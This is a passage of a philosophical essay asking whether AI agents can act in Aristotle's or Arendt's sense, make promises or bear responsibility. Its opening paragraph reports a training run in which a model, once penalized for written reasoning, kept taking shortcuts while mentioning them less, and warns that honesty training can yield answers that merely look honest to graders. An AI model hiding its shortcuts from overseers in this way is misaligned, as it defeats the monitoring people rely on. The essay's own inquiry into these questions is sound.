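Developers specified the target, but this matters less than what the training rewarded. Parents teach their children honesty too, and whether a derived goal can become an agent's own is a separate dispute. In the Gemini training run that Dragan and Popa described, Google accidentally penalized written reasoning. Afterward, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but kept taking them. Training for honesty could likewise produce answers that only look honest to whoever scores them. The tests should therefore include cases where the honest answer looks worse than a lie.

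Müller's account of craft suggests another test. If the AI agent would write a letter either correcting the mistake or concealing it, depending on the prompt, its ability resembles the doctor's knowledge, which needs someone's desire to direct it towards healing or harm. If the agent refused to write the letter concealing the mistake, its ability would be less like a craft.

The requirement of a firm character is harder to apply. A model's parameters stay the same from one errand to the next, so in one sense it is steadier than any clerk. But irrelevant wording in a prompt can still change its behavior. Engineers would have to vary the supplier, the amount and the tone of the letters over many runs before calling its honesty stable. The clerk's honesty may also fail when she is tired or angry. On Mariz's account, though, correcting the note helps make her an honest person, whereas the errand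 doesn't change the model's parameters unless developers use it in further training.

### A life that can go well or badly

A better defence of the argument begins with what acting well does for the person who acts. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle identifies happiness with activity in accordance with virtue over a complete life. On this view, living well mostly consists in acting well, so happiness isn't a reward for it. This explains how an action can be its own end without being pointless. The clerk may get nothing in return for correcting the credit note, but her life goes a little better than if she had kept quiet. The AI agent's correction may be good for the supplier, and perhaps for the company's reputation, but it's hard to see whose life goes better because the agent was the one who acted honestly.

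Someone who takes this view can accept every result of the honesty tests. The AI agent might treat honesty as an end in its behaviour and still lack praxis, because it has no life of its own in which acting well is part of living well. This condition applies regardless of the agent's species or who made it. It excludes companies, which can keep promises but don't have lives to live. Aristotle also excluded young children because he thought they weren't yet capable of such acts.

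The reply risks being circular, however. If living well consists mainly in acting well, we can't show that the AI agent is unable to act well just by saying that its life can't go well. We need a separate account of what it takes to have a life. Self-maintenance is one candidate, and present AI agents lack it. Feeling is another, since Aristotle held that people who don't enjoy acting justly aren't just. It is disputed whether any AI system enjoys anything, and a correctly worded letter to the supplier is poor evidence either way.

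The reply also doesn't rule out every possible machine. Aristotle noted that people call even some animals practically wise because they show foresight about their own lives. He still denied that animals could be happy, so looking after one's own life isn't enough for praxis. But if a machine had a life to look after and could also choose an honest act for its own sake, the fact that someone built it would be a weak reason to deny that it had acted well.

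## Can a machine take part in social action and bind itself?

A clerk can correct a credit note honestly without anyone ever finding out, but going on strike, forgiving someone and making a promise all require other people to recognize them as such. Several arguments against machine praxis start from these social actions and conclude that only a member of a community can act in the full sense, though they differ on what makes someone a member.

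### Beginning something among other people

Arendt's "action", unlike labour and work, takes place directly between people. Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, suggests negotiations and strikes as typical examples, and explains how action can also accompany labour and work. A machine at a shop's checkout can take a payment as well as a cashier can, but a customer and a cashier also recognise each other as free persons, which is separate from the payment.

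By that standard, most of the refund errand wasn't action for the clerk either. For a clearer case, suppose the company tells its accounts staff to pay small suppliers three months late. One clerk refuses, and by Friday half the department has joined her. Nobody could have foreseen this, since her colleagues might have laughed at her instead, and she can't undo it. Her refusal also showed who she is. Arendt distinguished this from what a person is, which includes qualities the clerk shares with many other people, such as being careful and stubborn.

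Arendt thought that people need two remedies, forgiveness and promising, because action is irreversible and unpredictable. Forgiveness releases people from what they have done. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Arendtian Action* (2014) quotes her view that forgiving is the only reaction that "acts in an unexpected way", so it is also a beginning. If the director punishes the clerks, he does what everyone expected. Promising gives people something to rely on when they can't know what others will do next.

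### Why Ohly thinks language models can't act

Ohly's most general argument is that a language model can't break out of existing chains of causes, because anything that seems new in its output is an effect of its program and training data. If people's actions also have causes, the argument applies to them too. It also conflicts with his account of speech. Ohly says people deal with each other directly even though they need sound waves to speak, because "action" and "material process" are different kinds of description that can fit the same event. So although a model's output is a computation, that doesn't by itself show that it isn't an action.

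Ohly's second argument is that people distinguish themselves from one another. A child adapts to her family, but he thinks she can adapt as an individual only because she was one from the start. A language model acquires an individual profile only through use, and many people can use the same model at once, each giving it a different profile. He concludes that the model differs from itself rather than from others. Arendt had written that action would be an unnecessary luxury if people were "endlessly reproducible repetitions of the same model".

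Part of this depends on which entity we call the agent, since a single running copy with its own memory file has only one history. Engineers could still duplicate that copy and its file, which nobody can do with the clerk. But it isn't obvious that being copyable affects whether something acts. If someone made a perfect double of the clerk next year, the original clerk would still have started the refusal in the accounts department. Copying matters more to who acted. If a hundred copies of an AI agent would all have refused in the same words, we can learn something about the model's training from the refusal, but very little about the copy that wrote it.

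Ohly makes the same point about machines that talk to each other. He thinks it makes no difference whether a model exchanges text with itself or with another system, because it processes the text in the same way. But if the supplier in the refund case also used an AI agent, and both agents ran on the same model, they would still have different files and different employers, and their negotiations could fail. Ohly's better reason for denying that the agents act together is that they don't form a community whose members grant each other the freedom to differ.

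Ohly considers the objection that people have also treated other people as instruments. He answers that slaveholders could do this only by ignoring a membership that enslaved people already had. If so, membership can't depend on whether others recognise it. But then we need some way to distinguish a member whom everyone ignores from something that was never a member, and Ohly offers only the claim that a person is an individual from the beginning. If "the beginning" means birth, his definition excludes machines without any examination of them.

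### What ChatGPT did then and does now

Ohly also reports that ChatGPT, when asked for its position, summarises opposing views without reaching a firm conclusion. He takes this "balanced indecision" as evidence that it can't share an opinion.

This is no longer true in general. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) compares answers to questions about gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. ChatGPT 5.1 answered plainly, as experts do, that the waves exist and that detectors have recorded them. A version based on ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts fringe science, answered that detectors had recorded something, but not ripples in spacetime.

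These questions have settled answers, so the comparison doesn't show how ChatGPT would respond to a political dispute. The second version does support Ohly's suspicion that a model's opinions depend on the material someone gives it. A student who had read only those ten papers might be just as wrong, although she could ask a physicist.

Ohly's conclusion doesn't depend on the observation. He says that Delphi, an AI model that strongly prefers one option, reaches its decisions by calculation rather than negotiation. He would therefore not accept either a firm answer or a balanced one as an opinion.

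He makes a more persuasive point about elections. Suppose a program could predict perfectly how everyone would vote, and the government used its forecasts instead of holding elections. The same party would win, but the citizens would no longer have decided anything. Producing the right result is therefore not enough for political action. But the program replaces the voters, so the example doesn't show whether a machine could take part alongside them.

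### New theorems and new beginnings

AI systems do produce new things. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) concerns a basic problem in computer science. Given a formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", we want to know whether some choice of true and false for its n variables satisfies every clause. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas. The new algorithm refutes this because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

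An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Unless somebody had refuted the hypothesis without telling anyone, no text in the training data contained the algorithm. So Ohly was wrong to call the novelty of a model's output only apparent. Claude also surprised the computer scientist Donald Knuth by solving a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026).

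But a new result need not be a beginning in Arendt's sense. A proof is more like a product of work, because it lasts, it is separate from its maker, and anyone can check it without knowing who that was. We can learn little from it about who found it. At about the same time, OpenAI independently announced a similar result from one of its own models. By Arendt's standard, a human mathematician working alone isn't acting either. She begins something in Arendt's sense when she takes a position among other people who can join, oppose or ignore her.

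Arendt's beginnings also require initiative, and the evidence that AI systems take it is less clear. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told a research model in the summer of 2026 to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open then. The model failed but improved a known result on a related problem. Nobody had asked for that improvement, though the model made it while working on an assigned task. The model would have come closer to Arendt's idea if, for example, it had then written to a mathematician to propose a joint project and she had agreed.

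Many companies would treat such a letter as a malfunction and switch off the model's access to mail. A beginning needs other people to respond to it, so software could fail to begin anything simply because nobody lets it. That failure would come from how people treat the software, which might change.

### Love letters and golf swings

Arendt's condition is hard to test. In *The shape of actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch proposed a social condition that led to a prediction. They called an action "mimeomorphic" if people don't expect it to vary with the social context, like swinging a golf club. They called it "polimorphic" if people do expect it to vary, like writing love letters, since the same letter sent every week soon stops counting as a love letter.

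Times Higher Education's *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (2000), a review of their book, gives more examples. Telling a joke is polimorphic because there is no rule for when a joke is appropriate, and a funeral is sometimes the right place for one. Balancing on a bicycle is mimeomorphic, and physicists can describe it with equations. Riding the same bicycle in traffic is polimorphic because the rider must understand what other road users expect.

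Collins and Kusch held that machines can't act at all but can mimic mimeomorphic actions, because copying the behaviour is enough for these. They concluded that people can automate a task only if mimeomorphic actions can achieve what people want from it.

Language models now write love letters adjusted to the recipient. In the refund case, the AI agent had to answer a refusal, and no single form of words is right for every refusal. If this task is polimorphic, Collins and Kusch's prediction was wrong. They could reply that the task must have been mimeomorphic all along, since a machine has managed it, but then no machine could ever prove them wrong. Their other claim, that machines only mimic action, doesn't depend on the prediction and needs a separate argument.

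### Growing up on the internet

Collins has since changed the emphasis of his criticism. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) says that earlier programs failed because they followed fixed rules and did not become socialised, which means absorbing a group's ways of speaking and judging from within. Language models come much closer to this because they learn from the language itself. His own research suggests that a person can absorb a great deal just by talking to a group's members. He twice passed a test that required him to pose as a gravitational-wave physicist.

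Collins now attributes the problem to the order in which a language model learns. Children first learn speech and basic moral ideas from their families, then written language at school, and later the special language of a profession. A language model starts most of the way through the second stage, learning from the whole internet with nobody to tell it whom to trust. Developers then correct its answers, which Collins calls "retrospective" socialisation. He suggests, admitting that this is speculation, that a baby learns what truth is because her parents always call the same object by the same name.

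This argument doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and learns about the world only from the internet. He thinks she too would form no stable picture of the world. The comparison is fair because the child fails the test for the same reason as the machine. Collins also allows that machines able to follow speech and recognise objects might one day have something like a childhood, and adds that if critics like him are proved wrong, "we will all have learned something".

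Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, apply the argument to scientists. In 2014, physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper, and their reasons came largely from conversations within a closed group of experts, which no model could have read. Collins and Thorne also describe how ChatGPT failed in 2023 to solve a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, but language models were solving it a year or so later. They think this happened because people had written about the variant in the meantime or developers had corrected the answers by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning, and they conclude that the "intelligence" is in the humans.

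That may be true of the puzzle, but it can't explain the 3-SAT algorithm, because nobody had written about that algorithm before the model found it. Still, the algorithm isn't much evidence about polimorphic action either, because a computer can check the proof, and whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on who is reading it or what has just happened to them.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is more relevant. The model filled in the form competently, but most temporary workers would have known without being told that a page about an unsolved murder is not the place to practise filling in forms. Collins and Kusch had this kind of understanding in mind. But one mistake doesn't show how often models or people make such mistakes.

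We could test this understanding on the refund errand. Suppose the files mention that the husband of the supplier's bookkeeper died on Monday. A considerate clerk would probably wait a few days before asking her for the money. But if the supplier were about to go bankrupt, the clerk might write the same day, with an apology, perhaps to somebody else at the firm. Engineers could vary such details and see whether the AI agent's behaviour changes in the right way. Collins would expect it to do worst with unwritten customs, such as always telephoning the owner about money in this trade. The clerk may have learned that custom in a conversation over lunch, so a fair test would give the AI agent a transcript of that conversation.

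### Sampling and choosing

Knowing how people make promises is different from making one. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that only a being that can commit itself is morally responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, whereas someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has not. Keshet thinks commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the person who has them, and the ability to regard an action as one's own. In his view, this kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.

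He denies that language models have it, partly because of how they produce text. Before it samples a fragment of text, a model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of option i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that option is

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

To keep the example short, suppose the AI agent chooses between two whole letters rather than fragments. A letter requesting a credit note scores 2, and a letter demanding cash a second time scores 1.

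| Temperature | Credit note | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

Keshet is right that the random draw isn't a choice. Raising the temperature makes the letters less predictable, but it doesn't make the agent any freer. The scores are a better place to look for a choice, because anything in the system that corresponds to weighing reasons would happen before the draw. The demand for cash might have had the higher score until the refusal and the contract reversed the order, and this reversal would occur at any temperature.

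Keshet also considers reasoning models, which may write out several lines of argument and select one. He says that they select by likelihood, consistency or a score that someone else has defined, and don't recognise reasons as reasons. The main disagreement is over this last claim, because his opponents ask what recognising a reason involves beyond responding to it in the right way.

### Keshet's replies to his critics

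Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so anything with the right organisation has that state, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a person might still have states that mean nothing to it. But functionalists also consider what happens between input and output, so this reply works better against a cruder theory based only on behaviour.

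He also grants that the kind of meaning he requires may have a physical basis. If so, the clerk's brain is a physical process whose states mean something to her, and he has to explain what that process has that a language model lacks. One candidate is contact with the world through the senses. He points out that models with access to images and sound often make little use of them and rely on text. But that is true of particular models, and engineers may be able to change it. The other candidate is a unified point of view from which the system endorses or rejects what it produces. He says there is no evidence that language models have one, but that doesn't show that they can't.

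Compatibilists hold that a caused action can be free if its causes respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern what a model does. Both descriptions can be true. Electrical signals govern what the clerk does, and she still responds to reasons, because different reasons would have led to different signals. We can test whether the AI agent also responds to reasons by changing them and watching what it does.

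Keshet's case is stronger on ownership. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom he cites for the compatibilist view, require a person to be responsive to reasons and also to have come to see herself as a fair target for other people's praise and blame. An experiment that changes the supplier's terms can't show that the AI agent sees itself that way.

Keshet last considers the objection that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. He replies that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another that it is fine to break one, with no way to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but a friend can remind them of what they said last week. A system that keeps nothing between conversations can't use such a reminder unless someone supplies the earlier text.

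### Keeping a promise

An AI agent with a memory file is in a different position. Suppose the supplier agrees to the credit note only if the company pays its next invoice within ten days. The agent writes "We will pay within ten days" and saves a note of the promise. On the eighth day, the manager tells it to hold all payments until the end of the month. The agent finds the note, tells her about the promise and asks for an exception. If she refuses, it asks the supplier for more time, and if the payment is late, it apologises.

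A system that can read its notes and send messages can record a commitment, try to keep it and revise it openly. Keshet says that a person who makes a promise can recognise whether she has kept it and can acknowledge or repudiate it. As far as its behaviour shows, an AI agent that handles a commitment this way does something like each of these things.

The company could go further and program the harness to release the payment on the tenth day, whatever anyone typed. That would not be a promise, just as a timer that keeps a safe shut until Monday morning isn't one. People do sometimes use physical constraints to bind themselves, as when someone gives her car keys to a friend before a party, but the commitment lies in her decision to hand over the keys.

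The promise in the letter bound the company, as it would have if the clerk had written it. In that case, she might also have felt that she had given her own word, and the supplier might have blamed her personally if the money came late.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that the AI agent lacks a position rather than an ability. Making a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge what you said, penalise you for breaking your commitment and stop taking your word. On this view, no test of behaviour could settle whether an AI agent can commit itself. Research showing that models can report on their own internal states doesn't help either, because no one can hold a model to its report, even if the report is accurate. Similarly, a bright fifteen-year-old may understand a loan agreement better than her parents do, but in most countries the bank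 can't hold her to it.

Keshet and Fenoglio agree about present AI systems, but for different reasons, so their views differ on other cases. The answers below are inferences from their positions.

| Case | Does it have a commitment of its own, on Keshet's view? | On Fenoglio's view? |
|---|---|---|
| A castaway resolves to eat one biscuit a day | Yes | Doubtful, since nobody can hold him to it |
| A company signs a contract | Doubtful, unless a company has a point of view | Yes |
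| The AI agent promises payment and keeps a note of it | No | No, since others hold only the company to it |
| A future AI agent has its own money, and people can sue it | No, unless it also has a point of view | Possibly |

The first two cases each challenge one view. Fenoglio relies on Wittgenstein's idea that a rule needs a shared practice, because someone alone couldn't tell following it from merely seeming to follow it. But the castaway can check by counting his biscuits. Keshet would have to say that a company's commitments really belong to the people in it, although the company may still owe the money after all of them have left. Both kinds of commitment seem to exist, so an AI agent might acquire one without the other.

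### Does anything matter to it?

Even if courts could take money from an AI agent, it is unclear whether that would penalise the agent. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts two views of agency that give different answers. On List and Pettit's "mechanistic" view, an agent needs only representations, goals and the capacity to act on them, so a fine can work as a penalty if the agent takes it into account next time. On the "volitional" view, from the philosopher Charles Taylor, things must matter to the agent itself.

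Taylor also distinguished weak from strong evaluation. On the eighth day, the clerk could just weigh the drawbacks of paying early against those of annoying the supplier, which is weak evaluation. If she asks what kind of person would break her word over this, she is evaluating strongly. Taylor thought that only beings who evaluate strongly have human agency, so he excluded animals as well, although he agreed that things matter to them.

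Dai argues that AI systems aren't moral agents on either view. On the mechanistic view, responsibility requires control, and a model that writes "A is better than B" hasn't done A by writing that. That was a reasonable argument about chatbots, but an AI agent that can pay invoices does control whether it pays a particular one. She also doubts that anyone could punish a model, since "improving" it isn't obviously a penalty.

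On the volitional view, Dai says that an AI system has no desire to be a particular kind of agent, and that a decision doesn't change it, because producing an output leaves the model's parameters as they were. A memory file weakens the claim that decisions don't change the system, since a note about today's promise can affect next month's decisions. Dai grants that training a model to judge its own answers against written principles might approximate strong evaluation, but objects that people wrote the principles. She also admits that no experiment can confirm or rule out strong evaluation in an AI system, which makes her flat denial hard to justify. On her own account, she can say at most that nobody has shown that anything matters to such a system.

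The supplier doesn't need to settle this before deciding how far to trust the AI agent. It could record which promises the agent kept, and ask for a manager's signature after a broken one. The agent would then have a small part of the position Fenoglio describes, because someone would assess its word separately from the company's. But if the money didn't arrive by the tenth day, the supplier would still send its reminder to the company.
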